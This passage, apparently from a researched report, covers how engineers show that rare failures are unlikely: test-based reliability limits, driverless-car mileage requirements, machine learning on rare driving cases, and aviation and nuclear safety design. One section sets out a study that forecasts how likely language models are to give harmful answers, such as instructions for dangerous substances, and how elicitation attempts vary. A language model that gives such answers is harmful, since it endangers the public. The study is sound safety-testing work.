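Littlewood and Strigini, looking back after 20 years, agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But they thought other doubts then became more important, such as whether the simulated environment is accurate and whether the test oracle, the program that judges each answer, would recognize a wrong one. Such doubts can limit how low a failure rate the tests can show. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some software fails once in 1,000 demands, and an independent 1% chance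 that the oracle cannot detect these failures. After any number of clean tests, there is still about a 0.1% chance that the software is bad and the oracle missed it. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at least one in a million, and more tests with the same oracle cannot bring it below that.

### RAND's mileage calculation

The best-known application of the rule of three is to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

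Since even a very safe fleet would eventually have a fatal crash, they also asked how far cars that were truly 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive for the difference to show. The cars would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the safer cars about 99, and chance can easily shift such totals by ten.

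Newer death rates hardly change these results. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic*, 2026). Its estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). The full-year rate may be higher, as it was in 2025, when the first-half rate was 1.05 (Potter, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, 2026). The table repeats Kalra and Paddock's calculations with each rate.

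| Aim, with 95% confidence | 2013 rate (1.09) | 2025 rate (1.10) | Early 2026 rate (1.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Show a death rate no worse than human drivers', if nobody dies** | 275 million miles | 272 million | 294 million |
| **Estimate a death rate equal to human drivers' to within 20%** | 8.8 billion miles | 8.7 billion | 9.4 billion |
| **Show that cars 20% safer than human drivers are safer** | 11.3 billion miles | 11.2 billion | 12.1 billion |

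As human drivers become safer, driverless cars must be tested over more miles to show that they are as safe. Kalra and Paddock note that the death rate from human driving fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a carmaker could spend years proving its cars safer than a standard that was out of date by the time it finished.

Testing the rate of less serious events takes far fewer miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for the simplest claim. But engineers can't infer a death rate from an injury rate unless they know how the two are related for driverless cars. A program might avoid most of the minor collisions that human drivers have and still make a rare mistake at high speed.

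Koopman considers the RAND paper dated. Besides the effect of software updates, he is concerned that companies can choose a flattering comparison, such as their cars' record in easy conditions against a human average that includes dangerous ones. He also argues that an acceptable average can hide a much higher risk in particular situations or for particular groups of people. These problems make safety harder to establish than the mileage alone suggests. However, Kalra and Paddock had a test fleet in mind, and robotaxi companies now accumulate miles much faster by carrying the public. Much of the evidence therefore arrives only after people are already exposed to the risk.

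### Starting from partial beliefs

When tests can't supply enough evidence, assessors can add what they know about the design, the developers and any proofs of correctness. This knowledge is hard to turn into a prior. An engineer may have good grounds for saying that a system probably fails less than once in 10,000 demands, but hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, and the result can depend heavily on the details of the prior.

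Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by requiring the assessor to state only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes, the method then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved this problem for the chance that software will handle a given number of future demands.

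Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a shutdown system fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and specifies nothing else about its failure rate. Before any tests, the chance of failure on the next demand could be about 10%, because the worst prior consistent with that belief gives the other 10% to a system that always fails. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the chance is at most about one in 7,200. After 10,000, it is at most about one in 9,600.

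The worst-case failure rate never falls below one in 10,000, however many tests the system passes, because the assessor's statement is consistent with a system that fails at exactly that rate. Testing has nearly ruled out a terrible system, but to claim a lower failure rate, the assessor would have to say more about how reliable the good systems are.

The worst prior also depends on the question, so an assessor can't use one pessimistic prior for everything. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior that is conservative for predicting the outcome of the next demand may not be conservative for a claim that the failure probability is below some limit.

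Assessors can apply the same method to doubts about the tests. The usual formulas assume that the result of one test carries no information about the next. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlations could, in the worst case, make a claim dangerously optimistic. For example, if demands came in groups of ten that always succeeded or failed together, a test of 46,000 demands would count as only 4,600 independent ones, and would support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000.

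### The probability of perfection

Some assessors may be able to justify a different belief, that the software has no faults at all. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) defines software as perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment. Zhao thinks that sufficiently simple software can be perfect, but that nobody can be certain it is, so assessors should ask how probable perfection is.

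Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar view in their retrospective. Good practice and proofs aim to remove faults or show that there are none, so they give evidence that the software is perfect but little direct evidence that it fails, say, less than once in a million hours.

Prior confidence that software is perfect is particularly valuable for systems with long lives. If an assessor starts with almost no opinion about the software, and it passes a test without failing, the chance that it will then run without failure for ten times the length of the test is 9%. If the assessor starts out 50% sure that the software is perfect, the chance is at least 60%, even with the worst assumption about how an imperfect version would behave. If the assessor starts out 90% sure, it is at least 93%. Over an unlimited future, these last two chances never fall below 50% and 90%, because perfect software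 never fails.

In the worst case, though, testing does not strengthen the belief that a program is perfect, because an imperfect program might have only faults too rare to appear in the test. Zhao acknowledges that some of his results are very conservative and proposes ways to make them less so, including a weaker idea of "quasi-perfection", which allows a tiny probability of failure.

The assessor's initial confidence must therefore come from somewhere else, most obviously from a proof. But people make mistakes in proofs, and a wrong proof gives no estimate of how often the program fails. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such data, it is hard to say whether a proof justifies 90% confidence or 99.9%.

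Littlewood's 2000 paper shows how even modest confidence that a backup is perfect could support a strong claim about the whole system. At Sizewell B, the primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. Suppose engineers can show that a primary system like this fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and that its backup has at most a 1% chance of being imperfect. If the primary system's failure and the backup's imperfection are independent, the chance that both systems fail on a demand is at most 10^-4 × 10^-2, or one in a million. Showing that rate with 99% confidence by testing the whole system would take about 4.6 million demands, while showing the primary system's rate of one in 10,000 takes about 46,000.

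Littlewood argues that this independence is more plausible than independence between the failures of two imperfect programs, which experiments on separately written programs have contradicted. But it is still an assumption, and if the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, that could both cause the primary system to fail and make the backup imperfect. The claim also depends directly on the 1%, which is a judgment, not a measured frequency.

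### Decisions before the evidence exists

Littlewood emphasizes that these are limits on what people can show before a system enters service, not on what engineers can achieve. He says the service records of recent airliners had supported the claims made for them in advance, but equally competent engineers had been wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket. Regulators have to decide before they know whether the engineers are right.

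Aviation's software guidelines at the time of the 1993 papers relied on good development practice and set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could show with enough confidence that software met one. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the guidelines were in effect requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that could not establish it. Some readers of their paper argued instead that the guidelines were right to leave out a number nobody could demonstrate.

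Ashmore gives an example of how an unrealistic failure rate can misdirect spending. Suppose an accident happens if a component with a failure rate of 10^-5 fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup, which has a failure rate of 10^-2, both fail. If analysts give the program an implausibly low failure rate, such as 10^-31, the component seems to cause nearly all the risk, and they will spend their money on improving it. If they can justify only 10^-2 for the program, the program and its backup together contribute 10^-4, ten times as much as the component. Even a rough estimate of the program's failure rate would show that the money should go to the program and its backup.

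Littlewood and Strigini suggested that society could accept less strict requirements for some systems, at least early in their service, as long as it openly treated this as a decision about acceptable risk. It could also choose not to use a system, or design the system's surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be ultra-reliable. British nuclear guidelines took the last approach, and did not let anyone assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. At Sizewell B, the experts decided that the evidence for the primary system supported only one in 1,000. The station's engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 was enough.

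## Experiments with machine learning on rare cases

Rare events make any system hard to test, and they also make a machine-learning system hard to build because it learns its behaviour from examples. During training, a program measures the system's errors on a batch of examples, then adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average error. If a dangerous situation makes up one example in a million and each batch holds 512 examples, the situation appears in about one batch in 2,000. Even in that batch, it accounts for only one of the 512 errors in the average.

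### The curse of rarity

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that this shortage is the root cause of driverless cars' trouble with the long tail. They use "curse of rarity" to mean that safety-critical events are so rare that most available data contain little information about them, so the amount of data needed grows dramatically as the events become rarer. Driving also suffers from a different and better-known problem, the curse of dimensionality, in which the amount of data needed grows with the number of variables that describe a situation.

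Liu and Feng's argument is mainly about noise. Suppose each example pushes one parameter up or down by one unit. Common examples push it up and down equally often, so they cancel out on average. Rare examples, which are one in a million, always push it up, the safe direction. The average push is then a millionth of a unit upwards. Random variation in the common examples hides this signal until the average covers about a trillion examples. If engineers ignore the common examples, the signal is as large as the noise after a million. They prove a general version of this. Under a simplifying assumption, ignoring the common examples divides the variance of each update by at least a million when rare events are one in a million.

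But those million examples would contain only about one rare event. Filtering removes noise but adds no rare events, so engineers still have to collect or simulate them. They also have to decide which data to keep. Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone may not be enough, because the system also needs to learn from near misses. Much of the recording before a crash may be useless.

The proof assumes that common examples have no net effect on how the system handles rare ones. This is doubtful, since training a car to recognize pedestrians at crossings should also make it better at recognizing them on a motorway. Experiments can measure how much learning carries over from common cases to rare ones.

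### Whether more data helps with rare cases

Developers ran the largest experiments on this question, using their own data. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo, a driverless taxi operator, trained 84 models of different sizes to predict the movements of road users, using 447,000 hours of human driving. They then adapted models from this series to drive a simulated car through 30-second scenes. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

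The number of failures fell as a power law in the computing power used for training, towards a constant that more computing did not remove. This is good evidence that larger training runs improve driving overall, but weaker evidence about rare cases, because the count includes both collisions and excessive caution and could fall while the rarest collisions stayed as frequent. The team also found that the best model for a given computing budget was about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same budget, which leaves more of the budget for data. The team suspected that driving models need this extra data to learn less common kinds of driving.

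*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) directly compared common and less common manoeuvres. The team, led by NVIDIA, trained networks on 16 to 8,192 hours of the company's driving data to plan a car's next three seconds from camera images. The errors in the table are average distances between the planned position after three seconds and the human driver's actual position. The last column shows how much data a network with 1.7 times as many parameters needed to match the smaller network's best result.

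| Manoeuvre | Share of data | Error after 4,096 hours | Error after 8,192 hours | Data the larger network needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lane keeping** | 91.8% | 0.90 m | 0.88 m | 2,970 hours |
| **Turning** | 5.2% | 1.79 m | 1.73 m | 2,597 hours |
| **Lane changing** | 3.0% | 1.58 m | 1.54 m | 1,815 hours |

The last doubling of the data reduced the error by about 2.5% for both lane keeping and lane changing, and by 3.5% for turning, so the less common manoeuvres were still improving about as much as lane keeping or more. Over the whole range of dataset sizes, however, lane keeping improved more than lane changing. Its fitted curve levels off at 55% of the highest error, compared with 64% for lane changing. The larger network reduced the need for data most for lane changing, the least common of the three manoeuvres.

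An average can hide such differences. When the team gave the smaller network three cameras instead of one, its error on turns and lane changes fell by 4% to 5%, but its overall error hardly changed because most of the data was lane keeping.

Collecting more data of the same kind soon became an inefficient way to improve. The team estimated that, starting from 8,192 hours of data, it would need about 4,000 more hours to reduce the average error by 1% and about 273,000 more to reduce it by 5%. Most of its earlier estimates of this kind had been too optimistic.

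Better plans also did not always produce better driving. In simulations of motorways with little traffic, the distance the car covered before leaving the road increased as the training data grew to 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km. The team attributed this partly to the fact that a network that copies human drivers learns little about situations they rarely get into, such as drifting towards the edge of the road, so a small error can put it in a situation for which it has no examples. Waymo's simulated failures kept falling with scale, but the two teams used different models, simulators and definitions of failure.

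*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of unusual scenes from Waymo's driving logs, such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, an automatic filter selected about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving 0.03%. The benchmark has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each. Human raters score three possible paths for a clip from 0 to 10. A model scores well if its path stays close to a highly rated one, and the lowest score it can receive is 4.

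In a comparison in *DriveMA* (2026), models score 0.6 to 1.3 points lower on a subset of specially selected difficult clips than on the whole test. However, the best score on the subset has risen faster, from 6.94 to 7.25, while the best overall score rose from 7.99 among the methods that Xu and colleagues described to 8.08. Deliberately collecting rare cases may be one way to make such progress. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios was more effective than sampling scenarios at random.

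These scenes are still far more common than the events that account for most of the risk of death. A situation that takes up one mile in 3,000 is about 30,000 times as common as a fatal crash on American roads. A model could handle every clip well without having been tested on hazards like those in Koopman's example, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles.

### Finding failures faster than they occur

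Engineers can use a simulator to make a rare event happen as often as they like. Suppose another driver cuts across three lanes in front of a car once in 100,000 trips, and the car crashes one time in ten when this happens. The engineers would need about 100 million ordinary trips to record 100 such crashes, enough to estimate their rate to within about 10%. In a simulator, they could include the manoeuvre in every trip and see about 100 crashes in 1,000 trips. They would then divide the simulated crash rate by 100,000 to get the real rate. This is a simple form of importance sampling, and here it reduces the number of trips needed by a factor of 100,000.

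The speed-up depends on knowing how often the other driver's manoeuvre happens. If it really happens once in 10,000 trips, the estimated crash rate will be ten times too low. The simulator must also contain the hazard. Suppose flooded underpasses would cause two more crashes per million trips, but the simulator has no floods. The true rate is then three crashes per million trips, but the estimate will stay near one per million however many trips the engineers simulate.

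Complicated traffic can also eliminate the speed-up. Liu and Feng explain that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable the engineers alter multiplies the number of runs needed by 1.5, ten variables multiply it by 58, and 50 variables by more than 600 million. So most such methods in 2022 could test only short stretches of driving with few other road users.

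Realistic simulation also requires other road users to react to the car. In a replay of recorded traffic, a driver who cuts in follows the same path whether or not the car brakes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes simulations in which the other vehicles respond. Waymo says no one can find every edge case on the road, and that these simulations let it discover and test some of the rarest events before its cars meet them. This is the company's own account, and it does not measure how many real hazards the simulations contain.

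Engineers can also take an adversarial approach, using a program to search directly for whatever makes the system fail, rather than trying to reproduce how often things happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that this search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss important ones if it looks at the wrong kind of input.

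In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) used language models to invent difficult scenes for a simulated robot. The robot, which had trained on 15 million random scenes, had to visit numbered tiles in the right order while avoiding obstacles. One language model wrote new scenes, another criticized them, and the simulation results guided the choice of further scenes. The researchers compared 512 of these scenes with 512 from each of two random generators, running each one 50 times.

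The robot succeeded in about 80% of runs on the random scenes and less often on the invented ones. Runs on the invented scenes generally ended with a higher reward, but more of them went very badly. In the worst scene, obstacles crowded the starting point, and the robot collided 89 times in 50 runs.

The invented scenes could differ from random ones only in their arrangement of tiles and obstacles. The researchers' instructions limited obstacles to a scale of 1 to 3. When they removed the description containing this limit, the language model produced obstacles at a scale of 4. The limit keeps scenes within the robot's intended environment, but it also prevents the search from testing how the robot would behave with a larger object in its way.

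### Forecasting rare language-model outputs

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in tests of the company's language models. A language model's answer to the same query varies randomly, so a query that gets a safe answer may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It measures how close the model came to failing. Extreme value theory needs this kind of measure, which many software faults lack.

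The method takes the ten queries with the highest probabilities in a sample and extrapolates from them to a larger number of queries. Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 10^-8 chance of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^-4 chance. The exponent has halved, and the method assumes that it will halve again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. One query in 10,000 should then have at least a 1% chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 10% chance.

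In the main experiment, the queries asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They report that 72% of all forecasts, and 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000, were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, which suggests that a minority of forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten.

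A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to scores from the whole sample, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation from the ten highest scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for keywords. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of success.

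The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the sample, while people send deployed models billions of queries a day. The researchers also assumed that later queries would come from the same distribution as the sample, but someone who wants harmful instructions may change tactics after a refusal. They had to specify each harmful behaviour in advance, so the method can't forecast one that nobody has thought of.

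### Retraining on failures

Engineers can fix a failure in ordinary software by changing the faulty code, but retraining a model to remove a failure may also change how it behaves in unrelated situations. A good experiment would check whether the original failure is gone, whether similar ones are gone too, and whether the model still performs as well on ordinary cases.

Xu and colleagues trained a baseline driving model further on the 2,037 training clips in their benchmark, which raised its score on a separate set of unusual scenes from 7.14 to 7.22. Giving the model images from more cameras then raised the score to 7.30, and letting it generate several answers raised it to 7.39. Training on rare examples therefore helped no more than either of the other changes, which added no examples. The test contained only unusual scenes, so it doesn't show how the training affected ordinary driving.

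Naumann and colleagues tried to stop their simulated car from leaving the road after about 1 km. They altered the training images to reduce the difference between real and simulated scenes, and separately enlarged part of the network. Neither change helped, and neither addressed the cause if it was a lack of examples of recovering from small errors. The researchers suggested adding examples in which a car steers back to the centre of its lane.

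Some developers want to avoid repeated retraining. *LiloDriver* (2025) proposes a driving system that keeps acquiring knowledge as it encounters new situations. The paper justifies this design by describing retraining for rare cases as costly and impractical, but that claim is not an experimental result.

Even a small side effect can outweigh a successful repair. Suppose retraining removes a failure that happens once in ten million miles, but adds 20% to the frequency of another that happens once in a million miles. Over ten million miles, the car would average one fewer failure of the first kind and two more of the second. Engineers would need about 165 million miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A large set of simulated tests could reveal it sooner if it included the situation that had become worse.

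### Reactive and proactive repair

Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), most of them at NVIDIA, argue in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* that repairing failures as they appear is structurally inadequate for systems that operate in the open world. They want developers to list the conditions a system must handle, connect each failure to one of them, and improve the system for that whole condition. If a car hits a stopped fire engine, for example, its engineers should work on making it stop for all public service vehicles.

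A mathematical model, not an experiment, suggests that fixing failures in groups is faster than fixing them one at a time. Suppose a system fails in 1,000 equally likely scenarios, and an attempt to fix one of them works half the time. Fixing them all takes about 15,000 encounters on average, and the last ten scenarios account for almost 40% of that total. Now suppose the scenarios form 100 groups of ten, and an attempt to fix a whole group works a quarter of the time. Fixing them all then takes about 2,100 encounters on average. The group approach would still be faster on average if its repairs worked only 4% of the time.

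This advantage comes from assuming that each repair can cover many failures, as in the variation on Koopman's example with 100 classes of hazard. Chang and colleagues accept that fixing failures one at a time may be enough if the possible errors are few or have little in common, or if broad repairs are far harder than narrow ones. They also accept that an urgent failure may need an immediate, narrow fix. Their model doesn't include repairs that make the system forget something, although they expect more frequent retraining to create more opportunities for such regressions.

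Chang and colleagues' main real-world example is weak. A Tesla hit a parked fire engine in a fatal crash in 2023, and in 2025 a Tesla knocked down child-sized dummies in a test involving a school bus. They infer that Tesla had fixed the problem with fire engines but not the broader problem. They base the first claim on finding no reports of similar crashes. They also describe the two cars as using the same system, but the headlines they cite refer to Autopilot in the first case and FSD in the second.

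A proactive approach also needs a good list of conditions. Chang and colleagues propose compiling it from documents such as safety requirements and driving handbooks, with help from language models. A hazard that these documents omit could also be missing from the list, just as a flood can be missing from a simulator. Chang and colleagues describe finding all the relevant factors as an open problem.

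Other developers expect more from broad training. They think a model trained on enough varied data will handle cases nobody collected. Waymo, which holds a version of this view, says that a few large models can learn from the data what is relevant, and that they benefit from the same scaling laws as language models. But it also uses a separate onboard system to check every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

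Some evidence suggests that broad training helps. NVIDIA's larger network reduced the amount of data needed, and the reduction was largest for the least common manoeuvre. Xu and colleagues also built a simple driving model from Gemini Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, using only the benchmark's training clips as Waymo driving data. It scored slightly below 7.54 on the full test, less than half a point behind the best of the more elaborate methods they described. However, the pretrained model may have learned about driving from other sources.

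The two positions are partly compatible, since broad training may remove many failures at once and a list of conditions can help engineers find what it missed. They differ on how much broad training will miss. NVIDIA's test routes were in different regions from its training routes, and some cities appear only in the test part of Waymo's benchmark, so these experiments show how models handle new places. To test how well they handle new hazards, researchers could remove every animal from the training data and then see whether the car stops for a cow.

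## How safety engineers design against events they have not seen

Most safety engineering starts with a list similar to the list of conditions that Chang and colleagues want for driverless cars. People who design airliners, reactors and railway signals list what could go wrong before the system has ever run. They also learn from failures in service, but they try to build the system so that even a failure nobody foresaw does limited harm.

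### Hazard analysis and fault trees

The main American account of the method for airliners is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises manufacturers on how to show that an aircraft's systems are safe. It replaced guidance from 1988 and accompanies a revised FAA regulation, *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

The analysis begins with what the aircraft has to do, not with its parts. Engineers ask, for instance, what would happen if the brakes stopped working or came on at the wrong moment. They grade each failure condition by its effects, from none to "catastrophic", meaning that two or more people die, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The cause does not matter at this stage, so even if nobody foresaw that a contaminated batch of hydraulic fluid could disable the brakes, the engineers have still planned for brake failure.

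The engineers then look for causes. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they ask how each part could fail and what would follow. In a fault tree, they start from the accident and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Safety engineers can estimate the frequency of an event that has never happened from failures common enough to appear in the records of individual parts. Suppose a chemical tank overflows if its inlet valve sticks open and its automatic cut-off also fails. The valve sticks about once in ten years. The cut-off fails if its level sensor is broken, which has a 0.1% chance, or if its relay is broken, which has a 0.05% chance. Engineers add the chances where either failure is enough and multiply where both are necessary. The result is 0.1 × 0.0015 = 0.00015 overflows a year, or one in about 6,700 years.

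Suppose technicians leave the cut-off switched off 1% of the time, and the tree omits this. The tank would then overflow about once in 870 years. The missing cause adds several times as much risk as everything in the tree, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal it.

Engineers can also miss combinations of failures. The FAA warns that failures with minor effects on their own may be catastrophic together, and that a part-by-part analysis usually covers only the most common ways each part fails. Its example of an obscure failure is an intermittent short circuit that prevents a monitor from detecting a fault. It helps to work down from the accident to its possible causes, because engineers can then ignore combinations that do not lead to it. For Wentworth's imaginary car, they could look for what would make it fail to stop, since they could not check all 1.2 billion sets of six subsystems.

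### Numerical targets

Aviation's target of 10^-9 failures per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted such hazards to cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million flight hours on Concorde. Analysing every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10^-9 per hour.

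The number is therefore part of a budget rather than an observed frequency. An aircraft with 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit, would exceed the original budget tenfold. The FAA adopted the number in 1982 and still uses it. The agency allows higher rates for milder effects, up to about 10^-7 per hour for conditions that might kill a few people and 10^-5 for those that might injure passengers.

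Many other industries use IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the failure rates for each level.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing on a demand | Dangerous failures per hour, if the system acts often or continuously |
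|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| **2** | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| **3** | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| **4** | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The second edition of the standard, published in 2010, is still current. The final text of the third edition's software part reached the approval stage in June 2026, according to *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a catalogue entry from DPS, Albania's standards body. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

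Software is hard to fit into these calculations. Hardware wears out, so engineers can get a failure rate for the fault tree from the records of many identical parts. Software fails only because of design faults. IEC 61508 includes a statistical method for estimating how often it fails, but aviation's software standard, DO-178C, rejects such estimates. Like the guidelines of the early 1990s, DO-178C relies on good development practice, with stricter procedures for software whose failure would do more harm.

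Daniels and Tudor side with aviation. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, argue that software failures are random because nobody can predict when an input that causes one will arrive, even though the program always fails on that input. The leap-day example shows that four years of use can omit a condition that is certain to occur, but it does not refute this argument. Good development practice does not establish a failure rate either, as Littlewood and Strigini objected.

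### No single failure may be catastrophic

Under American rules, manufacturers have to assume that any single part of an aircraft's systems can fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability", and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA makes an exception only for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree will not happen, and manufacturers cannot make that case with probabilities, such as a calculation that a valve fails only once in a trillion hours.

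This rule deals with unforeseen causes better than a numerical target does, because engineers who assume a failure can work out its consequences without knowing everything that could cause it. To rely on an estimated failure rate, they would need to have thought of everything that contributes to it. They can still misjudge the consequences, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could act on a faulty reading from one sensor.

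Hidden failures can also defeat the rule. If a backup has stopped working and nobody has noticed, one more failure is enough to cause the accident. If a backup fails once in a million hours and technicians check it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is already broken never exceeds about one in 1,000. If the main system fails at the same rate as the backup, the aircraft loses both at a rate of at most 10^-9 per hour. If technicians checked the backup only every 10,000 hours, that rate could reach 10^-8. The FAA prefers monitors that report a failure immediately, but accepts periodic checks where such monitors are impractical.

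### Margins, layers and containment

A margin is strength or capacity beyond what engineers expect the system to need. The FAA recommends margins to allow for "any undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions", but how much they help depends on the tail of the distribution. At the imaginary harbour discussed earlier, engineers who assumed a ξ of zero built a 6.6 m wall. Another metre would make flooding about seven times rarer if they were right. If ξ was really 0.2, it would only about halve the frequency, from once in 185 years to about once in 360.

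A beam that can carry twice its expected load will also carry one and a half times its expected load, but software often has no comparable margin. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that counts its runs with a 16-bit number. It works 65,535 times and then fails on the next run without warning.

Defence in depth means using several kinds of safeguard, so that each one limits the harm if those before it fail. In a nuclear power station, the control system keeps the reactor within normal limits, a separate system shuts the reactor down if it exceeds those limits, and a containment building holds in radioactive material if the fuel is still damaged. The later layers are particularly useful against unforeseen events because they do not depend on what started the accident. The FAA lists eleven such principles, including redundancy, warnings and crew procedures, and says one alone is seldom enough.

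Containment stops a failure from spreading. For example, engineers run hydraulic lines along different routes or prevent one program from overwriting another's memory. They can also limit the effect of a failure directly. Under American rules for aircraft brakes, a single failure may at most double the aircraft's stopping distance. The FAA found this satisfactory without an analysis of when and how brakes fail, because the circumstances vary too much for anyone to work out a frequency. However, a barrier works only if it blocks the route by which a failure spreads, so a wall between two computers will not stop a fault that arrives in a software update for both.

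### Operating limits and safe states

Engineers can avoid some hazards by limiting the conditions in which a system operates. Carmakers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain, which may exclude night driving, snow or particular kinds of road. A car restricted to motorways does not have to handle mountain bends, and fewer changes in the world can put it in a situation its designers did not foresee.

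But nobody can describe such a domain completely. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* gives the example of electric scooters, which carmakers had not planned for when they appeared on roads. Many data sets contain no scooters, so a detector trained on them would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. The car would then predict that the rider will move at walking speed, even though the area, road and weather are all within its permitted domain. A car also has to detect when it is leaving its domain, for instance as fog closes in.

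Many systems can retreat to a safe state. A train can stop, and a reactor can shut down, although it still needs cooling. An airliner in flight has no such state, so its control systems have to keep working.

Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, propose giving autonomous systems general rules for situations their designers never considered, such as slowing down when they cannot interpret what is happening. That rule can fail, as one of their own examples shows. During the 2011 tsunami in Japan, drivers who met the wave turned round and fled, but a car that stopped because it could not interpret the scene would have stayed in the wave's path. The researchers also suggest copying other road users, which might have helped here, since some of the drivers who fled probably had not seen the wave themselves. The proposals came from discussions with professionals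 and a student workshop, and the researchers did not test them.

### What redundancy is worth

The FAA treats several failures as one if engineers cannot show that they are independent. To see why, suppose a shutdown system has two channels, either of which can stop the plant, and each fails on one demand in 10^4. If their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in 10^8. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel too. These common-cause failures alone disable both channels on 0.05 × 10^-4, or 5 × 10^-6, of demands. That is about once in 200,000 demands, 500 times as often as if all failures were independent.

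A third channel would not help if the same causes disabled it too. To keep common-cause failures below one in 10^8 demands, the engineers would have to ensure that the channels shared no more than one failure in 10,000. They could hardly check this by testing, because a test of 46,000 demands, like the one on Sizewell B's software, would have about an 80% chance of showing no joint failure even if the channels shared 5% of their failures.

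Engineers therefore look for shared causes directly. For aircraft, they check which parts sit close together, since a fire or leak could disable several of them. They consider outside events, such as bird strikes and burst tyres, that could damage several systems at once. They also look for mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect every copy of a part. The FAA says these studies can reveal failures that engineers would not otherwise have foreseen. If nobody recognizes a shared cause, though, it remains in the system and the calculated failure rate is too low.

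### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

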